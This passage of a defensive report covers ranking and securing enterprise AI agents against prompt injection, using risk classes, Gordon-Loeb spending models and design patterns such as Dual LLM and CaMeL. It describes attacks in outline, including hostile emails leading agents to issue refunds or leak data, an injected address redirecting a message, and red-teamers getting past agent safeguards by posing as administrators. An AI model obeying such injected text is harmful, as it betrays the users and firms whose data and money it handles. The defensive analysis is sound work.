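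Suppose the payroll agent has one tool for reading salaries and another for web search. A session is combined only if it has both. If the firm runs the monthly payroll without web search and looks up tax thresholds in separate sessions without access to the salary tables, it has no combined sessions.

The support agent gains almost nothing from the same approach. Of the 16 possible sets of its four tools, the 12 that include the mailbox or the customer records fall in the combined class. With any of the other four, the agent could neither read a customer's email nor look up an order.

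Session labels are reliable only if software outside the model fixes the set of tools before the session starts and no text passes between sessions, for example through saved notes. The labels can also be updated while an agent is running. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes a gateway that uses them to enforce rules on each tool call.

For a first ranking of sixty agents, the reviewer should label each agent as a whole. This can overstate the risk of an agent whose sessions are properly separate, but it takes less time and doesn't rely on employees to choose safe combinations of tools. The firm can then check session separation for the few agents whose class depends on it.

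### How many agents are combined

Neelou and colleagues reported in June 2026 that 98% of the 100 agents they assessed had all three trifecta properties. The two exceptions were a general assistant and a data engineering agent, and every agent in the other eight categories had all three. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has repeated the figure. If it held within every firm, firms could hardly use the classes to rank their agents.

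The sample makes this hard to conclude. Neelou and colleagues chose agents to cover the ten categories and include the vendors that define each one. They looked for platforms for building agents and finished products that businesses already use. Such products sell partly because they connect to email, documents and company systems. A small internal program like the release-notes formatter would not have qualified. The 98% therefore describes well-known products, and because the sample was not random, nobody can calculate a margin of error for agents in general.

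The report also defines the third property in two ways. One passage gives it as outbound action, which is close to Willison's external communication, while the passage with the 98% figure gives it as the ability to execute tools. Almost every agent can execute tools, including the case summariser that reads customer email and records but cannot send anything, so some of the 98 agents might fail Willison's stricter test. But an agent needs only private data and untrusted content to count as combined under the two questions, so at least 98 of the agents would be combined if the researchers judged those two properties correctly.

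There are reasons to doubt some of those judgements. According to the report, some categories, such as contained conversational bots, score lower because they lack one of the three properties. Yet it also lists conversational agents among the eight categories in which every agent supposedly has all three. The researchers also relied on public evidence about each vendor's standard version, and they acknowledge that customers may configure the same product very differently. For example, an assistant has no sensitive access to company data if the customer never connects it to that data.

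Adversa AI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security for AI agents. It also leads the project and employs all three named authors, although its *Authors & Contributors* calls the project vendor-neutral. The Cloud Security Alliance is not a fully independent check either. Ken Huang, whom the report lists under the Alliance's name, contributed to the project, and his endorsement appears in Adversa AI's *Attack Surface × Blast Radius × Defense Controls*. None of this makes the figure wrong, and others can repeat the assessment because Adversa publishes its scoring rules.

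The count of 12,230 tools by Zhao and colleagues suggests how most agents could fall into the combined class even though few tools are dangerous by themselves. If agents had tools chosen at random from this set, about 3% of those with five tools would have both a tool that brings in outside text and one that reads private data, counting only confirmed capabilities. The share would be about 27% with twenty tools and about 95% with a hundred.

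The tools people find useful are more likely to read email or company data than tools picked at random. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and the customer support system for everyday work. These five connections put the agent in the combined class. Agents are also gaining more power to act. Tools that directly change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026, according to an analysis by Stein of 177,436 public tools, cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026).

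The hypothetical firm may well have a smaller share of combined agents than Adversa's sample, because it has simple agents that do one job. But if 98% of its sixty agents were combined, 59 would be in the top class. Securing those 59 would take the three engineers just over 39 weeks, compared with 40 weeks for all sixty. The engineers could use the classes to decide which agent to leave until last, but not where to start.

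A more detailed score doesn't automatically solve this. Under Adversa AI's published scoring rules, any agent with untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out gets at least 4.8 for attack surface, a measure of how easily someone could compromise the agent. In the report, 49 of the 100 agents scored below 5. If the 98 agents all met those conditions, at least 47 of them scored between 4.8 and 5, so the measure barely distinguishes those 47. They could still differ greatly in how many strangers can write to them, which records they can open and how much money they can move.

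## How the classes direct security spending

Once a reviewer has classified the firm's sixty agents, somebody has to decide what each class gets. The security budget for an agent pays for several kinds of work:

- **Design review.** An engineer traces what the agent reads and can reach, and asks whether it needs every tool it has.
- **Adversarial testing.** People or programs attack the agent before launch and after each important change.
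- **Monitoring.** Software records the agent's tool calls, and an analyst looks into anything unusual.
- **Approval staff.** Someone checks refunds, payments or messages before they go out.
- **Isolation.** The agent gets its own machine, account and network restrictions, so that an attacker who takes it over cannot move on to other systems.
- **Engineering time.** Programmers build limits into the payment system, the customer database and whatever else the agent uses.

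Reviews, isolation and engineering are mostly one-off costs until the agent changes. Monitoring and approvals cost money for as long as the agent runs, and approvals get more expensive as it does more work. If the support agent proposes 200 refunds a day and a clerk needs two minutes to check each one, the checks take almost seven hours a day. The firm would need a full-time clerk for this, even though it bought the agent to save clerks' time. Checking only the largest tenth of refunds would take 40 minutes a day.

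The quality of the checking also matters. The clerk would see 50,000 refunds over 250 working days. If each of the year's fifty hostile emails led to a refund, only one in a thousand would be fraudulent. People who approve 999 legitimate requests in a row tend to stop reading them. The Frontier Model Forum warns of this fatigue and says that some approval steps may create only "the illusion of oversight". A firm could therefore spend more on approvals than on anything else and get little protection from them.

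### What companies and governments recommend

Some commercial products already provide a classification like this one, which security teams can use to decide which agents to fix first. Microsoft Defender assigns a dedicated risk factor to agents whose combination of tools exposes them to indirect injection. In Microsoft's example, Defender recommends adding human approval to an agent with high injection risk and high autonomy. Defender also maps attack paths, such as a route from an internet-facing interface to an agent that draws on sensitive files in cloud storage. It would probably give the support agent the injection risk factor and list the payroll agent separately as connected to sensitive data.

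Microsoft's announcement includes no formula for the risk factor and no evidence that flagged agents are easier to attack. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender's protection for agents is still in preview and centres on agents that a firm has registered with Agent 365, another Microsoft product. Unregistered agents may therefore be missing from the queue.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises monitoring guidance by Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees several security products at Amazon Web Services (AWS); Eric Johnson, a fellow at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation; and three AWS specialists. They advise firms to monitor the highest-risk agents first, recording what those agents do in enough detail to spot odd behaviour. Firms should then collect at least 30 days of data before tuning the rules that raise alerts. Detection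 systems built around human employees need this tuning because an agent's normal bursts of rapid activity can look like an attack.

Help Net Security points out that the 30 days leave a gap, because the riskiest agents keep running while the firm collects data. At the rates assumed for the support agent, about four hostile emails would arrive in that month, with roughly an 8% chance that one succeeded. If one did, the firm might record the theft as part of the agent's normal behaviour. Rittenhouse and Johnson's most important recommendation is that software refuse every tool call the firm has not explicitly allowed. This requires no baseline, so it works from the first day. They would also send high-impact actions to a person regardless of the system's confidence, and let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high.

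AWS's *Agentic security*, a post by Rittenhouse about the same guidance, recommends designs in which no single component has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. AWS sells monitoring tools, so its emphasis on monitoring is unsurprising, but this recommendation could reduce the need for them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a ban on the full trifecta may suit higher-risk uses, which would affect a budget similarly. The firm would pay once to redesign the agent, or give it up, instead of paying for approvals and monitoring every year.

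The joint government guidance of May 2026 is stricter. In it, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out both the support agent and the payroll agent, so the firm would not need to spend anything on securing them. The agencies also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before handing it to an agent.

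For agents that do go ahead, the agencies recommend rating each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily someone could reverse it, then choosing safeguards to match. Moderate-stakes actions might need agreement from several agents, and high-stakes actions might need both that agreement and a person's approval. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. High-risk agents should run in separate domains. Analysts should prioritise cases where a safeguard was triggered or a human reviewer refused an action.

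One of their invented scenarios resembles the hypothetical firm. An organisation's agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts, and someone adds a third-party scheduling component with broad access. An attacker compromises the component. Because the system checks permissions only at start-up, the agent can still call sensitive account functions, and the attacker moves from it to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Isolation and a permission check on every request might have helped, but money spent on protecting the support agent's mailbox would not have.

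The agencies rate actions, while Microsoft rates agents and their tools. Firms can combine the two approaches, using the classes to decide which agents get an engineer first and the ratings to decide which of an agent's actions the engineer restricts. But none of these organisations recommends a share of the budget for each class, reports what firms spend, or documents in its guidance how far such rankings have changed budgets.

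### A minimum for each class

The table lists a reasonable minimum set of measures for the firm. Those marked "Inference" follow from the reasoning behind the classes, not from a named source.

| Applies to | Minimum | Source of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent | A named owner, a record of what the agent can reach, a way to stop it, and a new review when its tools or data change | OpenAI |
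| Every agent | Software that refuses any tool call the firm has not allowed | Help Net Security, on the SANS and AWS advice |
| Neither | A yearly check that the agent still belongs in this class | Inference |
| Input-only | A machine that holds no company credentials | Inference |
| Input-only | A short attack test before launch and a regular look at a sample of conversations | Inference |
| Access-only | The narrowest permissions that the task allows | Australian Cyber Security Centre |
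| Access-only | Human approval for actions with a high impact | Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| Access-only | A quarterly check on who can write to the agent's sources | Inference |
| Combined | Everything listed for access-only agents | Inference |
| Combined | First place in the queue for monitoring, with 30 days of baseline data | Help Net Security, on the SANS and AWS advice |
| Combined | Separation from the firm's other agents | Australian Cyber Security Centre |
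| Combined | Tests with hostile instructions hidden in content the agent retrieves | OpenAI |
| Combined | An independent check before the agent sends money, changes records or contacts customers | OpenAI |
| Combined | A decision on whether the agent needs both properties | Inference, from the Frontier Model Forum's suggested ban |

None of these organisations uses the four classes, so this report inferred which class each measure in the table belongs to. For example, OpenAI recommends testing and independent checks for agents in general, and the government agencies don't define a high-risk agent as one that combines untrusted input with sensitive access.

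An agent's class affects what the firm spends money on as well as how much. An access-only agent is unlikely to receive input from attackers, so the firm spends on managing its permissions and keeping malicious content out of its sources. For an input-only agent, which will certainly receive such input, the firm spends on making sure attackers can't reach anything sensitive through it.

The inventory in the top row costs little, and firms that skip it may face more expensive breaches later. IBM's 2025 research, cited by Help Net Security, found that breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of ungoverned AI. Those organisations may well have had other security weaknesses, so the whole difference can't be attributed to unrecorded AI.

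The minimum controls for low-risk agents should also be light. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed alternatives. For example, if the release-notes formatter needed three signatures, someone would paste the notes into a personal chatbot account instead.

Suppose 12 of the firm's sixty agents are combined, 18 are access-only, 10 are input-only and 20 have neither property. If an engineer spends ten working days on each combined agent, two on each access-only agent, one on each input-only agent and half a day on each of the rest, the total is 176 days. Three engineers can finish in just under 12 weeks, compared with 40 weeks if every agent gets ten days. The combined agents are a fifth of the total and get about two-thirds of the time.

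### Testing the split with the Gordon-Loeb model

The split above assumes that the agents with the highest risk should get the most money. But if no amount of money would make a high-risk agent much safer, the money would do more good elsewhere.

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models this choice for a firm protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. Without further spending, an attack succeeds with probability v, called the vulnerability. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that an attack happens at all. Here the year's hostile messages are certain to arrive, so L is simply the loss. Spending z dollars on security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before.

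In the simplest version of the model, spending z reduces the probability of a breach from v to v/(az + 1), where a measures how productive the spending is. If a is 0.00001 per dollar, spending a total of $100,000 halves the probability, $200,000 cuts it to a third and $300,000 to a quarter. Gordon and Loeb used this value of a in a numerical illustration, and nobody has measured a for AI agents.

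The firm wants the largest possible gap between the loss it avoids and the money it spends:

net benefit = vL − vL/(az + 1) − z

At any level of spending, one more dollar avoids a further vaL/(az + 1)² of expected loss. The firm should keep spending until that figure falls to one dollar, which happens at

z = [√(vaL) − 1]/a

If the result is negative, even the first dollar avoids less than a dollar of loss, so the best amount to spend is zero. The table applies this to the four agents, using the yearly chance of a loss from the earlier expected-loss example as v.

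| Agent | v | L | Loss avoided by the first dollar | Best spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | 0.636 | $1,000,000 | $6.36 | about $152,000 |
| Payroll agent | 0.02 | $1,000,000 | $0.20 | $0 |
| Public bot | 0.636 | $5,000 | $0.03 | $0 |
| Release-notes formatter | 0.02 | $5,000 | $0.001 | $0 |

Spending $152,000 on the support agent's security would lower its yearly chance of a loss from 64% to 25% and its expected loss from $636,000 to about $252,000. After paying for the security, the firm would be about $232,000 better off. The firm should not try to eliminate the remaining 25%, because each additional dollar spent would avoid less than a dollar of expected loss.

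The result is more lopsided than the ranking by expected loss. The payroll agent ranked second but gets nothing. With this value of a, an agent merits spending only if its expected loss exceeds $100,000, and the payroll agent's is $20,000.

That cut-off depends only on a. If security work were ten times as productive, any agent with an expected loss above $10,000 would qualify for spending. The payroll agent would get about $4,000, and the support agent would need about $70,000, less than half as much as before. If the work were a tenth as productive, the cut-off would be $1 million and even the support agent would get nothing. The firm would face an expected loss of $636,000 a year with no worthwhile way to protect the agent as it stands, which is a good reason to shut it down or redesign it.

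### A ceiling of about 37%

Gordon and Loeb also showed that the best spending is always well below the expected loss. The breach function above belongs to a family in which the denominator can be raised to a power β of 1 or more, giving v/(az + 1)^β. The best spending, as a share of the expected loss vL, can never exceed

[β/(β + 1)]^(β + 1)

The limit is 25% of the expected loss when β is 1 and about 30% when β is 2. As β grows, it approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%. For the support agent, the 25% limit is $159,000, which is close to the recommended $152,000. The 1/e limit would be about $234,000.

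A manager can use this to judge a sales pitch. Under the model, $400,000 a year is far too much to pay a vendor to protect the support agent, even though it is less than the expected loss of $636,000. Gordon and Loeb point out that vendors tend to talk about the potential loss, here $1 million, which makes almost any price look reasonable.

Gordon and Loeb proved the ceiling only for two families of breach function, and relaxing one of their conditions can justify spending up to the whole expected loss. They also assumed that security has no fixed costs. If an engineer needs a week to understand an agent before improving anything, the cost of that week is in addition to the ceiling, and fewer low-risk agents are worth individual attention.

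### When the most exposed agent gets less

In the second family of functions, spending z reduces the probability of a breach to v^(az + 1). Spending has very little effect when the vulnerability v is close to 1. At v = 0.98, for instance, the first $100,000 lowers the probability only to 0.96, compared with 0.49 under the first function.

Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell a business unit. So many employees and business contacts know about the plan that stopping every leak would cost too much, and the company does better to spend its money on something else. Gordon and Loeb conclude that managers may need to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information.

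For the support agent, the second function gives about $234,000, more than the first function gives and almost exactly the 1/e ceiling. The result changes sharply as more hostile email arrives. The table keeps the damage at $1 million and each email's chance of success at 2%.

| Hostile emails a year | Chance of a loss | Best spending, first function | Best spending, second function |
|---|---|---|---|
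| 10 | 18% | $35,000 | $67,000 |
| 50 | 64% | $152,000 | $234,000 |
| 70 | 76% | $175,000 | $268,000 |
| 112 | 90% | $199,000 | $0 |
| 200 | 98% | $213,000 | $0 |

If the second function were right, the firm should stop protecting the support agent once attackers became persistent enough. Whether it is right depends on what the firm buys. Suppose it buys a filter that stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Against 200 hostile emails, the filter lowers the yearly chance of a loss only from 98% to 87%, because the attackers have so many tries. That looks like the second function. A deterministic control that closes off a route altogether works however many emails arrive, so its benefit doesn't shrink as v approaches 1. The second function is therefore a reason to spend sparingly on filters for a heavily attacked agent, but a much weaker reason to stop protecting it.

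The model also assumes that spending reduces only the chance of a breach, while the loss L stays fixed. For an agent, reducing the damage may be easier than preventing the breach. For example, limiting how many records the support agent can open and how much it can refund might cut the worst loss from $1 million to $200,000. The expected loss would then fall to about $127,000, even if the agent were still as easy to trick. Under the first function, the best amount of further spending would be about $13,000 instead of $152,000.

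Gordon and Loeb's general principle is that the key to security spending is how far it reduces the expected loss, not the vulnerability or the expected loss itself. Spending on combined agents usually reduces the expected loss substantially, because the loss is large and there are several places to reduce it. An engineer who cannot narrow a particular agent's access or inputs should move on to the next agent.

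### Why a zero in the model still leaves a minimum

Three of the firm's four agents get nothing under the model, although the table of minimums gives something to every class. Shared controls explain much of the difference. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their model leaves out investments that protect several sets of information at once, and much of what a firm buys for its agents does this. One gateway can check the tool calls of all sixty agents, and one inventory can list the agents.

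Suppose twenty of the firm's agents have the same figures as the payroll agent. Each has an expected loss of $20,000, which is too little to justify spending on that agent alone, but together they have an expected loss of $400,000. If one control protects all twenty, with the same productivity as before, the best amount to spend on it is $100,000, or $5,000 per agent. That spending would halve the expected loss to $200,000 and leave the firm $100,000 better off. This assumes the control works equally well for every agent, which is more plausible for a log or a gateway than for a rule about refunds.

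The model also covers only injection. The payroll agent's 2% is the chance of a successful injection in a year and excludes the chance that the agent misreads a table or that an employee abuses the agent. Narrow permissions and good logs help with those problems too, so their full value is higher than the calculated value.

Attackers can also change their plans, which Gordon and Loeb did not model either. A thief who finds the support agent well defended may try the showroom agent, or look for a way to put text into the payroll agent's sources. The figures for the neglected agents would then get worse because the firm had protected the others.

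Finally, the model assumes that a firm cares only about average losses. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses for this reason. A 2% chance of losing $1 million has the same average cost as a certain loss of $20,000, but a small firm that couldn't survive the larger loss would sensibly pay more to avoid it. Such a firm might protect the payroll agent even though the formula gives zero.

The minimum also pays for an owner and an up-to-date record, so that the firm can notice when an agent's figures change. With the figures used here, the payroll agent would merit individual spending once it received six or more hostile items a year. Giving it web search could bring it to that level.

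### Ranking the combined agents

The firm cannot start on all its combined agents at once. They differ in how much damage each could do, how exposed each is and how much work each would take to fix.

Firms can rank deployments by potential damage using three criteria from OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs: what the agent can affect, which actions it can complete without another decision, and how hard the effects are to reverse. If the support agent issues a fraudulent refund, the firm may recover some of the money, but it can't recall a customer database that a thief has copied through the agent. Coordinator agents should usually rank higher because they control other agents.

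Exposure depends on how many strangers can write to the agent, how easily they can do so, and whether they see its responses. An address on the firm's website is more exposed than a form open only to registered suppliers. Exposure also depends on the model and its safeguards.

The cost of the repair is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with the danger. Once the firm has estimated all three, it can rank its combined agents by the expected loss that each week of engineering would avoid:

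priority = (expected loss before the repair − expected loss after it) ÷ engineer-weeks

The table compares four combined agents from earlier examples: the support agent, the web-form refund agent that can't see customer records, the payroll agent after it gains web search, and the showroom agent. The figures are invented. Each repair removes 80% of the expected loss. The payroll agent encounters five hostile web pages a year, while the others each receive fifty hostile messages.

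| Agent | Damage | Yearly chance of a loss | Expected loss | Loss avoided | Engineer-weeks | Loss avoided per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-form refund agent | $150,000 | 64% | $95,000 | $76,000 | 0.5 | $153,000 |
| Support agent | $1,000,000 | 64% | $636,000 | $509,000 | 4 | $127,000 |
| Payroll agent with web search | $1,000,000 | 10% | $96,000 | $77,000 | 1 | $77,000 |
| Showroom agent | $20,000 | 64% | $13,000 | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |

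The refund agent comes first because an engineer can fix it in half a week, even though its expected loss is less than a sixth of the support agent's. If one engineer does both repairs, fixing the refund agent first delays the support agent's repair by half a week, which adds about $4,900 in expected losses. Fixing the support agent first delays the refund agent's repair by four weeks, which adds about $5,900. The difference is only $1,000, far less than the error in the estimates.

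Starting with the showroom agent would be a more serious mistake. It would delay the support agent's repair by a week and cost about $9,800, compared with $800 for making the showroom agent wait four weeks. Rough estimates are enough to avoid errors of this size. A reviewer who can't put dollar figures on the agents could rate damage, exposure and repair effort as low, medium or high, and would probably still put the showroom agent last.

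While an agent waits for its repair, the firm can pay for a temporary measure. A clerk could approve the support agent's refunds for the four weeks that engineers need, or an administrator could switch off the refund tool and let the agent only draft replies for staff to send. The approvals looked too expensive as a permanent arrangement, but four weeks of them would take about 133 hours of a clerk's time, and the firm can stop most of them once the payment system enforces its own limits.

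The engineers should also update the ranking after each repair. If the work on the support agent removes 80% of its expected loss, about $127,000 remains, which is still more than either the refund agent or the payroll agent started with. But the next improvement to the support agent will probably cost more and achieve less than the first, so the engineers should compare it with the repairs still waiting before continuing with that agent.

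## Moving an agent out of the highest-priority class

An engineer securing a combined agent in the highest-priority class can make attacks less likely to succeed, or remove one of the properties that put the agent there. Under the expected-loss formula, the support agent starts with a loss of about $636,000 a year. A filter that stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed lowers this to about $395,000. If software instead kept all but one hostile email a year away from the model, the expected loss would be $20,000. If narrower access cut the damage from $1 million to $5,000, the expected loss would be about $3,200, even if the model were just as easy to trick.

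Filters, warnings in the prompt and better-trained models don't change an agent's class, because the agent still reads strangers' text and has the same access. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared several such defences on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model. Attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases without a defence, 44.6% when the harness repeated the user's request and 49.2% with Spotlighting. A classifier that looks for injections lowered the rate to 9.5%, but the agent then completed only 40.1% of ordinary tasks, down from 82.7%. These attacks used fixed wording, and attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often.

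NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, reached a similar conclusion after six months of testing agents. According to NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the team regularly got past instructions to avoid risky behaviour, even when a second model checked the first. Sometimes the testers only had to claim to be administrators. They also led agents towards a forbidden action in small steps, or asked for a routine software installation that ran their own code. To change an agent's class, an engineer needs a deterministic control that removes untrusted input or sensitive access.

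### Meta's example designs

Meta illustrates its Agents Rule of Two with Email-Bot and three other invented agents. The table adds the class each design would have under the two questions.

| Design | Restriction | Class afterwards | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email-Bot, trusted senders | It reads mail only from people the user trusts | Access-only | Help with mail from anyone new |
| Email-Bot, test environment | It has no sensitive data or systems | Input-only | Help with the user's real mail |
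| Email-Bot, approved recipients | It writes only to trusted people, or a person checks each draft | Combined | Quick replies to strangers |
| Travel assistant | A person confirms each action, and it opens only web addresses from trusted sources | Combined | Booking without supervision |
| Research assistant | Its browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins | Input-only | Sites that need the user's account |
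| Internal coder | Software filters everything it reads by author | Access-only | Outside bug reports and documentation |

The two designs that still combine untrusted input with private data satisfy Meta's rule because they can no longer act or communicate freely. A firm should therefore keep checking that this restriction holds.

**Limiting inputs** suits an agent whose useful material comes from known authors. The internal coder has to change production systems, and its developers want it to work quickly with few human approvals, so the remaining option is to restrict its inputs. People then spend some of the time they would have spent approving actions on checking blocked sources.

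Verifying authors wouldn't help the support agent, because a thief can become a customer. The firm could restrict the format instead. If customers chose a problem from a menu and typed an order number that software checked, the model would receive no text that an attacker had written. Chromium does something similar when it converts a picture into plain pixels before a privileged program reads it. The firm would lose customers' own accounts of what went wrong, though, and reading those was one reason to use a language model.

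**Narrowing access** means reducing what the agent can reach, including through credentials that aren't on its list of tools. The research assistant's browser starts without saved logins, so a malicious page can't use it to get into the user's bank account. Meta would also limit the private information the assistant receives beyond the first request, and tell the user how their data might be shared.

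Hiding a credential from an agent is useful but may not narrow the agent's access. McKerchar describes a design in which the agent asks for a tool by name and a separate process adds the credential. If the agent can still write the web request, an attacker may be able to have the credential sent to the wrong address. A sealed tool prevents this by fixing the address and the form of the request, so the agent supplies only a few parameters. An attacker could still misuse a sealed refund tool without seeing its credential, so the payment system needs its own limit on what the tool can pay.

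**Restricting outward actions** removes the last step of an attack. Meta's travel assistant can't open web addresses it writes itself, because it could put private data in them. It can open addresses that a trusted source returns, but may be unable to check a hotel's prices if that requires adding dates to the address.

A list of approved recipients stops an email agent from sending data to a stranger, but internal messages can also do harm. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn that an injected email could make an assistant ask a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. The list would not block this message because the colleague would be an approved recipient.

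### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting that applies this kind of restriction to ChatGPT, limiting how it can interact with outside systems. The setting launched on 13 February for organisations using the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers versions. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves.

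Lockdown Mode limits or turns off:

- live web access;
- images in responses;
- Deep Research, including shopping research;
- Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks;
- network access from Canvas, a workspace for text and code;
- live connectors to other services;
- file downloads.

ChatGPT can still read stored copies of web pages, but no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so a malicious page can't make ChatGPT send private data to an attacker's website. The restriction on images blocks the kind of route that EchoLeak used against Microsoft 365 Copilot. OpenAI turns some features off completely because it can't otherwise guarantee the safety of the data.

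OpenAI originally designed Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said that most users did not need it. At organisations with managed accounts, administrators can choose which apps remain available in Lockdown Mode and which actions each app allows. If an administrator leaves on an app that sends messages to arbitrary recipients, an injection may be able to use it to send data out. Even if every such route is closed, an injection in a stored web page could make ChatGPT's answer misleading.

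OpenAI uses "Elevated Risk" labels in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and its coding agent Codex to mark certain network features whose risks the industry has not fully dealt with. A developer who gives Codex internet access sees the label with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. Some users may leave a feature off after seeing its label, but the label doesn't disable the feature, so it doesn't change the agent's class. OpenAI plans to remove each label once it considers the feature safe enough for general use.

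### Changing properties during a session

An agent doesn't always need its properties at the same time. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access but no access to internal systems. It then makes a one-way switch, losing the ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to compare competitors' public prices with the firm's confidential costs. The agent first collects the competitors' prices from the web. The harness then turns off the browser and every tool that can send or change anything before opening the cost database. The agent displays its comparison to the employee as plain text. A malicious web page may still influence the comparison, because its text remains in the prompt, but the agent can't send the costs to anyone else.

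The switch has to be one-way because the prompt now contains both a stranger's text and private data. Turning the browser back on would add the last capability an attack needs. If the employee wants more web research, the harness should start a new session and carry nothing over from the old one, not even saved notes. Ordinary software must make the switch rather than the model, because an attacker may already have influenced the model.

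Disabling communication alone isn't enough. If the agent could still edit the cost database, a prompt injection from the web could make it alter the firm's records.

The order matters too. An agent that has read the costs can't safely search the live web, because it could leak them in a search term or web address. It would need stored pages like those in Lockdown Mode. If the payroll agent looks up tax thresholds in a separate session, software can limit what reaches the salary session to a number in the expected range. An attacker might still make that number wrong, so somebody should check it against the official source.

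### One model to plan and another to read

Some agents need private data, untrusted text and powerful tools for the same task. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed giving such an agent two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

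If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then sends a command to summarise VAR1, and the quarantined model writes the summary. The controller stores it as VAR2 and displays it to the user. An instruction in the email could distort the summary, but couldn't make the privileged model delete the inbox, because that model never receives the text of the email or the summary.

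The privileged model may receive an answer from the quarantined model if software can check that the answer belongs to a fixed list of labels, such as "complaint" or "question". Passing on any other text would let an injection reach the model with the tools.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes software harder to build and assistants less pleasant to use. Researchers at Google DeepMind later identified a security flaw in it as well. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead. The substitution is hidden from the privileged model, which carries out the same steps but sends the document to the attacker.

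### Six design patterns

Willison quoted a principle about untrusted input and consequential actions from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who also collected six designs that separate untrusted text from an agent's choice of actions.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Select a permitted action that the user didn't want, if it is in the request |
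| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Change the data that the program handles |
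| Context-minimisation | Software deletes the user's wording once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query |

All six patterns make the agent less flexible. A developer using the action-selector pattern has to foresee every useful action, and an agent with a fixed plan can't add a step when it finds something unexpected. Map-reduce works only if the task divides into separate pieces. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept these limits because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

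A fixed plan isn't enough if its steps are too powerful. For example, an assistant that organises a user's files might commit in advance to two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Similarly, if an email assistant's fixed plan includes a search and a reply, an injection could change the search and hide the results in the reply as invisible characters.

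### CaMeL on one request

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) addresses the weakness in the dual-model pattern by tracking where each value came from. As in the code-then-execute pattern, the planning model first writes a program. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains CaMeL using a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

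1. The planning model sees the user's request and the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, asks a quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the email with tags, called capabilities, that record its source and who may read it.
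3. The quarantined model looks for the address. Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to return a thief's address, and the model follows it. The program requires an email address at this point, and the thief's address has the right format.
4. The interpreter stores the address and records that it came from the email. It doesn't show either of them to the planning model, so the injection can't add a step to the program.
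5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a security policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients. Bob's address would pass if the user had approved it earlier. The thief's address fails, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

The dual-model pattern has no equivalent of the last step, so it would have sent the reminder to the thief. CaMeL's protection therefore depends on its policies, which someone has to write and maintain. A policy that trusted every address in the inbox would have allowed the thief's address.

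*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) identifies another limitation of CaMeL, which checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool call. A long task can therefore run almost to the end before failing for lack of an approval that it was always going to need. The paper's extension checks some rules against the whole program before it starts, and prompts the planning model to repair a program that would break them.

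### CaMeL's security and its cost

Hempel and colleagues ran agents on AgentDojo with and without CaMeL. The benchmark has 629 attack cases and 97 ordinary tasks.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
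| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

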